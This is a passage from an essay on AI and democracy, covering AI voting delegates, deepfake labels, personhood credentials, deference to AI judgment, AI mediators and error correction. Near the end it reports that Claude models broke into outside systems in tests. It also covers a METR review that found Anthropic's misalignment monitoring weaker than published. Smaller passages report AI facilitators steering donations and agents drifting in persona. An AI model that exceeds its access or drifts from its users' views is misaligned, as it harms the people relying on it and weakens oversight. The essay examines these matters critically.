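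Another proposal accepts AI participation but limits each citizen to one AI delegate. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines training each delegate on its citizen's views and having it vote on every piece of legislation. Votes would stay equal however much computing power anyone owned. But if most delegates ran on the same few models, a single bias could shift millions of votes at once. Lavi acknowledges that someone might also shift votes by manipulating the delegates' sources of information. Lavi is less worried about privacy, suggesting that people now care less about political anonymity. That overlooks an important reason for the secret ballot. Voters can't easily sell their votes or be bullied into changing them if they can't prove how they voted, and a delegate with a readable record of their preferences would provide that proof.

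### Labels

The mildest rule about identity requires AI content to carry a label. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video) to disclose this visibly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

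The exemptions from the AI Act's labelling rules matter for political debate. People acting in a purely personal capacity don't have to label their deepfakes. AI text on matters of public interest needs a label only if it has had no human review or editorial control, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains. These exemptions spare someone who uses AI to improve her grammar or translate her opinion from having to label the result, but they could also let an organiser avoid labelling AI-written posts by giving them to hundreds of volunteers to approve.

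Compliance is patchy even where labelling is easiest. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects. When the researchers uploaded AI content that still carried its standard marks, the platforms labelled 61% of it and commonly removed the marks afterwards. American state laws on deceptive AI content in elections have had no clear effect so far. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in AI use between candidates who campaigned under such laws and those who did not, although federal candidates under these laws used slightly less AI.

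Labels may also fail to make AI-written messages less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages on public policy. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but people who knew that AI had written a message changed their minds about as much as everyone else. This makes sense if people are persuaded mostly by the claims in a message, as the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. Other studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that labels can make people believe true claims less and unlabeled misleading content more.

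That is a good reason not to rely on labels to protect people from persuasion, but a weaker reason not to use them against false signs of public opinion. A reader who knows that 50,000 of 60,000 posts came from AI can ignore those 50,000 when she estimates what her neighbours think, even if some of the AI posts' arguments convince her. The more serious problem is that labels depend on cooperation, and people who run fake accounts have strong reasons not to label their posts.

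### Counterfeit people and proof of personhood

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went much further in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. He compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money and argued that governments should outlaw making them or passing them on, with very severe penalties. Fake banknotes harm more than the people who accept them, because they make everyone doubt real ones, and Dennett thought counterfeit people would damage trust between citizens in the same way. He hoped technology companies would build in something like the marks that stop photocopiers from reproducing banknotes.

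The comparison with counterfeit money explains the harm well but is less helpful about enforcement. A central bank issues every genuine note and can say how to recognise one, but no institution does the same for people. If software can't reliably detect AI writing, enforcing the ban online means asking people to prove they are human, and many have good reason to stay anonymous. The ban would also be hard to enforce against someone running a freely available model in another country.

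Personhood credentials are meant to let people prove they are real without giving up anonymity. Steven Adler and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations set out the idea in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them only one digital credential. Websites can then confirm that a user holds a valid credential without learning who the user is.

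One way to do this is to store a secret number on the person's phone. For each website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym, and it generates a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to some valid credential. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so she can't open a hundred accounts there. Two sites that compare their records can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one person, and neither can the issuer.

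In the forum of 10,000 people, credentials and a limit of one post a day would cut the operator of 1,000 agents from 50,000 daily posts to one. Members could still rent out their credentials, but if 2% rented them to the operator, the operator would control 200 of the 10,000 daily posts, instead of five-sixths of the total. Credentials also would not show who wrote a post, since a member could post text written by AI.

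Verifying that accounts belong to real people raises serious objections. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring people to use their real identities would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Good cryptography offers partial protection by preventing the issuer from seeing what a person posts. But a government that issues the only credential can refuse one to its opponents, and a later government could demand a version that it can trace. Having several issuers would weaken that power but would let one person collect several credentials.

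Attempts to build such a system have already run into some of these problems. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, verifies people by scanning their irises. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues favour verified but anonymous posting, with periodic checks and perhaps small fees. Requiring even this for all speech would be excessive. The argument in an anonymous pamphlet is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. But a petition, poll or public consultation is meant to show officials how many people hold a view, so its organisers have a much stronger reason to check that the participants are real people.

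## Whether people should defer to machines that judge better

An accurate count of real people's opinions doesn't measure whether those opinions are right. If an AI system is reliably right more often than the public, following it would produce better decisions than letting people argue and vote. Voters who reject a sound flood defence also put their neighbours at risk, whereas a patient who ignores a better diagnosis mostly harms himself. People already defer to pilots and pharmacists instead of voting on their decisions, and the case for deferring to AI on public questions extends this habit to politics.

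### When a crowd beats an expert

The best-known argument that majorities judge well is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number of voters, n, each choose the right answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

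where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The table applies this to a group of 101 voters and to an AI system that is right 90% of the time.

| Who decides | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|
| 101 independent voters, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| The AI system | 90% |
| 101 copies of the AI system, by majority vote | 90% |
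| 80 independent voters at 60%, plus 21 who follow the AI | 93% |
| 50 independent voters at 60%, plus 51 who follow the AI | 90% |

As a group, the voters in the first row are right more often than the AI, although the AI is right more often than any one of them. Those in the second row would be right more often if they followed one member chosen at random instead of voting. The copies, as before, gain nothing from voting. A panel of different AI systems would do better, and three with independent errors would be right 97% of the time. But developers train their models on much the same text, so the models probably share many errors.

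The last two rows show a less obvious drawback of deference. Everyone who starts following the AI becomes more accurate, going from 60% to 90%, but the group becomes less accurate because the people who follow the AI all make the same mistakes. Once 51 people follow it, they form a majority, and the other 50 can't change the result.

This is a good argument against everyone consulting the same chatbot, but it makes real electorates look better than they are. If ten million independent voters were each right 51% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, and at 49% it would almost never be right. Real electorates fit neither case, because voters read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. Many of their errors therefore coincide too, and on some subjects they may be closer to the second row than the first. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters are systematically mistaken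 about economics. An AI system only has to judge better than the actual electorate, not the ideal crowd in the theorem.

Goldstein and Salib defend democracy but concede that the epistemic argument for it, that it produces more accurate decisions, may be less compelling in the far future. Voting will add less accuracy if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. They rely more on other arguments, including that voters can remove bad rulers peacefully and that democracy lets people with different values compromise.

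### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund would deny that an AI system should rule just because it knows better than the electorate. He accepts in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. Elsewhere, he argues against the view that if some people know what society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks the step from knowing to ruling needs a further premise, and he calls leaving it out the expert/boss fallacy.

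Estlund's premise is that expertise justifies power over people only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He applied this to economists and college graduates in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with Caplan. Even if economists do know best, some citizens could reasonably doubt it, and he thinks this alone defeats the economists' claim to rule.

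In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan had also pointed out that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said that some bosses can be legitimate. More broadly, he holds that majority rule can meet his test more easily because it does not require anyone to accept that other citizens are their betters.

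Estlund's test gives a strong reason not to defer to AI for now, because a reasonable person can doubt a system over who trained it, what they left out, or whose interests it serves. But some of these doubts could fade. If a system had out-predicted every human economist for 30 years, refusing to believe its inflation forecasts might no longer be reasonable. The test would then no longer support leaving inflation forecasts to voters, though it might still support letting them decide what to do about inflation.

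*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes another reply to Estlund, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, because they have no right to impose incompetent decisions on others, whether or not anyone else has a right to rule. This argument could justify taking votes from people, but it doesn't justify giving them to an AI system. It also seems to need a fixed standard of competence, like a driving test, so voters who met the standard would still meet it if AI systems came to judge better than they do.

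### Whether people can tell when to defer

Deference also has a practical problem. In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues that an expert's authority has to make up for weaknesses in the judgment of the people subject to it. It can't if those people find it as hard to work out which expert to obey, and what that expert requires, as to judge the question themselves. He thinks that citizens in a society with many outlooks will either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones.

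The experiments by Jones and colleagues on AI advisers that persist in wrong answers are the best test of whether people can identify a machine worth deferring to. Across four experiments, 1,057 participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

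| Experiment and final question | Correct answers revealed? | Persuaded, adviser always right before | Persuaded, right half the time | Persuaded, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: the right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
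| 4: one they were fairly sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: the same, with human advisers | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, people did not detectably adjust to the adviser's record. In the final conversation of the third experiment, both advisers argued for a wrong answer. An AI that had been wrong every time before persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time, a gap that could be chance. These figures measure how much people trusted each adviser given its record, not how often they accepted good advice.

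With feedback, people did learn, but they also became easier to mislead. Two-thirds abandoned a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, because the adviser had been right four times before. A company or government could exploit this by running an honest adviser for years and then using it to mislead people on one important question.

People's trust started high and fell mainly when they saw evidence of mistakes. Even then, they only partly acted on what they had noticed. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7, yet it persuaded them 61% of the time. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

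In these experiments, confidence was a poor sign that someone was right, which weakens the natural advice to defer when unsure and stand firm when confident. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that true claims had an advantage over false ones of only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident, but 17 points among those who were 90% confident. However, only 21% of participants' initial answers came with that much confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no more resistant, though those who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

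These were mostly students with no money at stake, and five short conversations are not much experience. Someone who uses an AI system for years might judge it better. But in politics, feedback is slow and ambiguous. If unemployment falls after a government follows an AI's advice on taxes, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

An institution could test AI systems on citizens' behalf by asking them thousands of questions that will later have clear answers, such as how many patients hospitals will admit next year, and publishing how accurate they were. People would then need to trust only the institution, much as airline passengers trust aviation regulators. A good score would justify deferring to an AI on similar questions, but it would be weak evidence that the AI's advice on whether to lower the voting age is sound.

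### What people lose by not judging

Mill had a different objection to letting others decide, which applies even if they judge correctly. In *On Liberty*, he argued that people develop their judgment and moral preferences only by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he asked what sort of human beings the subjects of a perfectly good despot would become.

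Mill wanted better judges to have more influence but never to decide alone, because that would leave other people no reason to think. He would have given educated people extra votes, provided they could not use them to outvote everyone else.

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota applies a similar worry to government offices. An algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, until the officials who are supposed to check it seldom override it, partly because they have forgotten how. He cites the Dutch system for monitoring welfare benefits, which ran with little human intervention and contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The scandal helped bring down the Dutch government in 2021.

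That case shows the danger of deferring to a bad system, whereas Mill's point was that deferring even to a good one makes citizens worse at judging. There is less evidence for that. Sorota cites a Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary above their Google results opened far fewer links. They checked less, but they may have been just as able to check. Voting every few years never gave people much practice at judging, and they can also get it in their jobs, families and clubs.

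Mill's argument also gets weaker as the stakes rise for other people. It is a good reason to let someone choose her own career badly, but a poor reason to adopt a worse vaccination policy, because children would die so that adults could practise deciding. The practice might be worth the harm if AI systems were only slightly better than people, but if they were much better, Mill's defenders would have to find less harmful ways for people to practise.

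The philosopher John Danaher objects to deference because people may be unable to understand the systems that govern them. In 2016 he argued that government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even if it improves them. In his view, citizens should be able to follow the reasons for a decision and take part in making it. Both become harder as decisions depend more on systems whose reasoning people cannot understand. Danaher doubted that society could easily resist such systems or adapt people to them.

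One answer is that most citizens already can't follow a central bank's models. But other economists can, and they can tell the public when the bank has made a mistake. If no human expert could follow an AI's reasoning, people would have to rely on other AI systems to tell them about its mistakes, and debate experiments have already revealed difficulties with that.

Better explanations would solve Danaher's problem for simple enough decisions. But Sorota replies that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", since people also want someone to be accountable to them and a way to appeal. Another problem is that if an AI can write a convincing explanation for any decision, a convincing explanation is no longer good evidence that the decision was right.

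### Questions that accuracy cannot settle

The jury theorem requires a right answer, and many political questions have none that all sides would recognise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in the United States over who should receive donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the allocation system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they would probably gain. Critics questioned whether it was fair to older people and whether it took enough account of medical urgency. After 20 years and repeated public consultation, a new formula with ten variables won wide praise from doctors and patients.

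An AI system might predict far better than any doctor how many years of life a treatment would add. Better predictions would not show how much an extra year for a 30-year-old should count against a 65-year-old's more urgent need. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers, which a superintelligence might know. But it would be very hard to prove that it knew them, because nobody could score its moral judgments the way they could score its forecasts.

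An AI system might instead predict what people would want. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer interviews a single voter and uses the answers to work out who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to discuss AI summaries of public opinion. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, since the questions and the method of combining answers help shape the result. They would use such summaries to help people think about where to go, never as binding decisions. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that even a perfect reading of citizens' judgments would not show that those judgments came from informed debate. Nor would it replace deciding together and being accountable for the result.

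Reserving value questions for people would still leave much of politics to AI, because many disputes, like the one over prison sentences, are partly factual. If AI settled the factual parts, voters would have fewer decisions to make, though those might be the most important ones. Somebody would also have to decide which questions are factual and which are about values, and an AI that did this could take over a value question by describing it as a technical one.

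### AI as a mediator

AI could also help people reach their own judgments instead of replacing them. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public discussion. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, perhaps 32 of them.
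3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts for the group to read.
5. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system writes new drafts that take account of the criticism.

The second model in effect simulates an election among the group's members. Tessler and colleagues report that this step contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

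Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred its statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the system but not in groups that talked without a mediator. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the researchers then repeated the test with a group chosen to represent the British population, which discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour online sessions.

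The 56% preference for the AI is a small lead over people playing the role of mediator. But the AI took seconds where they took minutes, so it could make this kind of discussion much cheaper. The groups had at most five members, however, and in a group of 1,000 nobody could read every opinion to check that a summary was faithful. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within each of ten clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

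Combining opinions level by level could distort them if each level simply followed its majority. A view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would prevail, although only 216 of the 1,000 residents held it. Random seating would make this very unlikely. The Habermas Machine also looks for statements that dissenters can accept, and after the round of criticism it gave minority views more than their proportional weight. But the example shows why the method of combining opinions needs as much scrutiny as the AI. People might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and the experiments were not designed to test for this.

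Some critics doubt that common ground is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, argues that democracy was never meant to resolve people's disagreements. Mill would have partly sympathised, since a statement that offends nobody may leave out the part of the truth that only the dissenters had noticed. Some people may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

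### A mediator can steer

A mediator that chooses what to repeat can also influence what a group decides. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with 879 people and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. The larger of two studies compared groups with and without an AI facilitator.

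The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed. But they changed where some of the money went, although nobody had instructed them to favour any charity. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller when the facilitator prompted people with questions, and 3.8 points smaller when it summarised the discussion. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators kept restating unusual proposals, which gave those proposals more weight.

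Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, even though people took turns no more equally than they did without one. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard against steering.

The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the researchers did not test human facilitators, who might steer just as much. Still, the jury theorem gives one reason to worry more about AI. A thousand human facilitators have different quirks that partly cancel out, but one model running a thousand meetings may push them all in the same direction without any single meeting looking suspicious.

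### Advisers and delegates for every citizen

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who also receives consulting income from Meta, has a more ambitious plan. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he proposes AI tools that help citizens and governments see problems clearly, understand trade-offs and challenge power. He accepts that no amount of intelligence can eliminate conflicts of values. The first part of his plan is better information. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that where American newspapers covered politicians more, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. AI might bring the same benefits to people whom no newspaper serves.

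The second part is a personal delegate that watches council meetings, files comments on proposed rules, claims benefits and suggests how to vote. It does more than Lavi's voting bots, and it addresses a problem that the Habermas Machine does not. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still need time to write them and read the replies. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Busy people could then take part, but someone who never checks what her representative says is again deferring to a machine, even if it started from her opinions.

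Hall's own experiments give reasons to keep checking AI delegates. When he had AI recommend votes on shareholder proposals, it matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. Agents that he gave repetitive, grinding work more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists, so a delegate's politics might drift away from its user's. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read a lot of the party's website and very little from established newspapers. A group of agents that Hall asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and accomplished almost nothing else.

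Hall thinks researchers can fix these faults, and wants to start with low-stakes decisions such as school board meetings. The third part of his plan, rules for the companies that run the agents, is harder. If a citizen asks her delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it, she currently has no way to verify that it is following her instructions and not the company's. Hall wants companies to owe users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that make violations detectable. Even then, a delegate could follow her instructions faithfully and still shape her opinions through which information it gives her.

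## Finding and reversing mistakes when machines know more than their critics

Even an AI system that deserved deference on average would sometimes be wrong, and somebody would have to notice. Error correction, a society's ability to notice that a belief, policy or choice of ruler was mistaken and reverse it, is probably the best reason to keep debate open when AI systems know more than people do. This argument requires much less of citizens than the jury theorem does.

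### Dropping bad rulers and bad policies

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political philosophers since Plato had gone wrong by asking who should rule, because any answer, whether the wise or the workers, encourages people to give that group unchecked power. He preferred to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He valued democracy chiefly because it lets citizens get rid of a government without bloodshed.

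Goldstein and Salib point out that voters' ignorance matters less on this view. Someone who doesn't know what the interest rate should be can still tell that she has lost her job and that her rent has doubled, and vote against the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Free speech helps because it lets people say that things are going badly and find out whether others have the same trouble.

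A simple model shows how much this can achieve. Suppose a government reviews its policy on some question once a term. It drops a bad policy with probability d and mistakenly drops a good one with probability f, and each new policy is good with probability p. In the long run, the share of the time it has a good policy is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

| Who chooses new policies | Bad policies dropped each term | Good policies dropped each term | Time with a good policy |
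|---|---|---|---|
| People, right 60% of the time | None | None | 60% |
| AI, right 90% of the time | None | None | 90% |
| People, right 60% of the time | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| AI, right 90% of the time | 50% | 10% | 98% |
| AI, right 90% of the time | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| AI, right 90% of the time | 10% | 50% | 64% |

(The first two rows assume no reviews at all, so the figure is just the chance that the original choice was good.)

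People who choose fairly badly but review their choices do almost as well as a much better AI that nobody can overrule. The best arrangement is for the AI to propose policies and for people to be able to drop them. Goldstein and Salib prefer a similar arrangement, in which a superintelligent AI could defend its proposals in public but would have no special power to impose them. They suspect that such an AI might struggle to persuade people to accept unusual ideals.

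The last two rows show that reviews help only if people can tell good results from bad ones. If a persuasive campaign turned people against the policies that were working, they would do worse than if they had left the AI alone. The model also assumes that a government can undo any mistake.

Goldstein and Salib argue that error correction will matter more in the far future. The range of possible futures will be wider, so governments will be less sure what their policies will do. Bad policies could also last longer, for instance under dictators with very long lives. These points show that error correction would be more valuable, but they don't show that it would work better. For example, a dictator who expected to live for 500 years would make elections more valuable, but would also have plenty of time to learn how to prevent them.

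### What only people can report

An AI system might know more than any expert and still lack what ordinary people know about their own circumstances. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point about central planners in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. No planner has all of this knowledge, but prices let people act on what others know without anyone having to collect it.

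Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could get much better at combining information. But they doubt it could replace markets in drawing information out of people, because much of what people know is tacit, or hard to put into words. A commuter may not know how much a quicker journey is worth to her until she has to choose between two fares. Hayek's stronger view, published in 1968, is that the information may not even exist until she chooses.

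An argument similar to Hayek's about prices applies to speech. A nurse may know that patients lie on a certain form because they fear losing their benefits. An AI that had read everything written about hospitals might not find this out until the nurse told someone, and she won't if she could lose her job for complaining. The economist Amartya Sen thought this kind of silence contributed to the Chinese famine of 1958–61, when local officials reported harvests that did not exist and no free press contradicted them.

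An AI with enough data from sensors, purchases and private conversations might learn about the form before any journalist did. Public debate would then be less necessary as a source of facts, but people would still need to be able to speak freely, because patients who suspected that a chatbot reported on them would soon lie to it too.

### Whether weaker critics can correct stronger minds

The physicist David Deutsch, who built on Popper's work, is the most optimistic that people and machines could criticize each other's ideas. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that all knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, and that people can in principle understand any explanation that anyone else can. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that creates new explanations as people do, would therefore be a person. Its ideas would begin as guesses, contain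 mistakes and improve through criticism, as ours do. It might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to make up for that.

If Deutsch is right, no AGI could have ideas permanently beyond human criticism. But people have limited time. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person does nearly three years' thinking in a day, and a person who relies on another computer to summarise that thinking has to trust the summary. Deutsch was also describing a machine that would be a person in his sense, and he wrote in 2012 that research had made no progress towards one. An AI system could outperform people at most tasks without being such a person, and then nothing guarantees that it would revise its ideas when somebody found a fault in them.

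Critics often don't need to understand everything an expert does. A patient who knows no medicine can tell a surgeon he is about to operate on the wrong knee. As Blasi notes, Mill thought a society's progress depended on what its average members believed as well as on its great thinkers. Correcting an expert is harder when the critic can't point to a fact as obvious as which knee is injured.

### Finding an answer and checking it

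Weaker critics have the best chance when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. One recent example concerns elliptic curves, mathematical objects that help protect many internet connections. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of curves from the National Security Agency (NSA). Several came with a seed, a 160-bit number used to construct the curve, and the NSA never explained where it got the seeds. Some cryptographers suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

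People searched for years without success. According to Inc. Russia, the researcher Steve Weis filed requests for records in 2018, but NIST had no documents and the NSA stopped replying. The usual story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke phrase. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda and others offered a reward in 2023, worth $36,864 if the winner gave it to charity.

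In October 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the answer in less than half an hour, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes. The model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and wrote a program to compare the seeds with 34 possibilities. In several seeds, the top bits of each block were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. The model then worked out the generator's internal state from the remaining bits and ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was a date and time. The seed for the most widely used curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

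Checking this result doesn't take the ingenuity that finding it did. Anyone can start lrand48 from that time, read off candidate 1,842 and compare all 160 bits. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that the researchers published their code and every starting time and candidate number. Valsorda reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he had reproduced the result.

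A coincidence is almost impossible. A year has about 32 million seconds, so even 2,000 candidates for each second would give only about 6 × 10¹⁰ combinations, while there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. If the seed had come from somewhere else, the chance that any of these combinations matched it would be less than one in 10³⁶.

The model could not explain the seed of one other curve, and several of the curves' starting points are still a mystery. The result also doesn't prove that the NSA meant well, although such a simple procedure left it much less room to hide a weakness.

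Mathematicians can now check much harder arguments with programs such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The blogger thezvi mentions a Lean proof from Claude in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. People can rely on such a proof without following every step, but they have to trust Lean, and somebody has to check that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

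Most public questions can't be checked this way. Even if a government knew exactly how shorter prison sentences affected crime, no experiment or proof could show whether reuniting thousands of families was worth a few extra burglaries. People can only argue about it, and change the policy if enough of them dislike the result.

### An outside review of an AI company

An AI company's claim that its systems are safe is also hard to check, because much of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely.

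In October, three METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but could not independently confirm that Anthropic had described the evidence correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

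Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So the risk could rise as the models improved, and the company might not notice.

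After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 published pages carefully could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company left out specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

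The reviewers saw little in October, but METR had much more access in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was part of that work, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers had published everything they wrote in October, but this time Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about the speed-up, so the public had to take more on trust.

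The reviews did lead to some corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing for inspection also helped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, and reported three. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

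The cryptographers could check their answer against a 160-bit number, but METR had nothing like that to check its answer against. It could say that Anthropic's argument was weaker than it looked, which is useful, but it couldn't say whether the models were safe.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Popper's citizens can learn only from failures they survive. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that people have mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. He thinks this approach has worked thousands of times for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol. It would not work if someone discovered a cheap, simple way to kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a discovery may be possible.

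If each four-year term carried a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, a society would have about a 60% chance of getting through 50 terms without one, however well it corrected its other mistakes. Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's own use of its models separately, but reaches much the same conclusion about both, that safeguards would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm. That conclusion is much less reassuring for irreversible threats, because nobody could undo the harm if the safeguards failed.

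A liberal can reply that people should have the argument earlier. Popper preferred small reforms to grand redesigns, partly because small mistakes are easier to notice and reverse. Governments can try most policies on a small scale and demand much stronger evidence for the few steps they could not reverse. In an encouraging example from Nielsen, scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly explained its dangers and abandoned the work before anyone had made a mirror bacterium.

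This reply works only if somebody sees the danger coming. Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. But giving a ruler or an AI system enough power to prevent every catastrophe would also be hard to reverse, and if it proved to be a mistake, there might be nobody left with the power to correct it.

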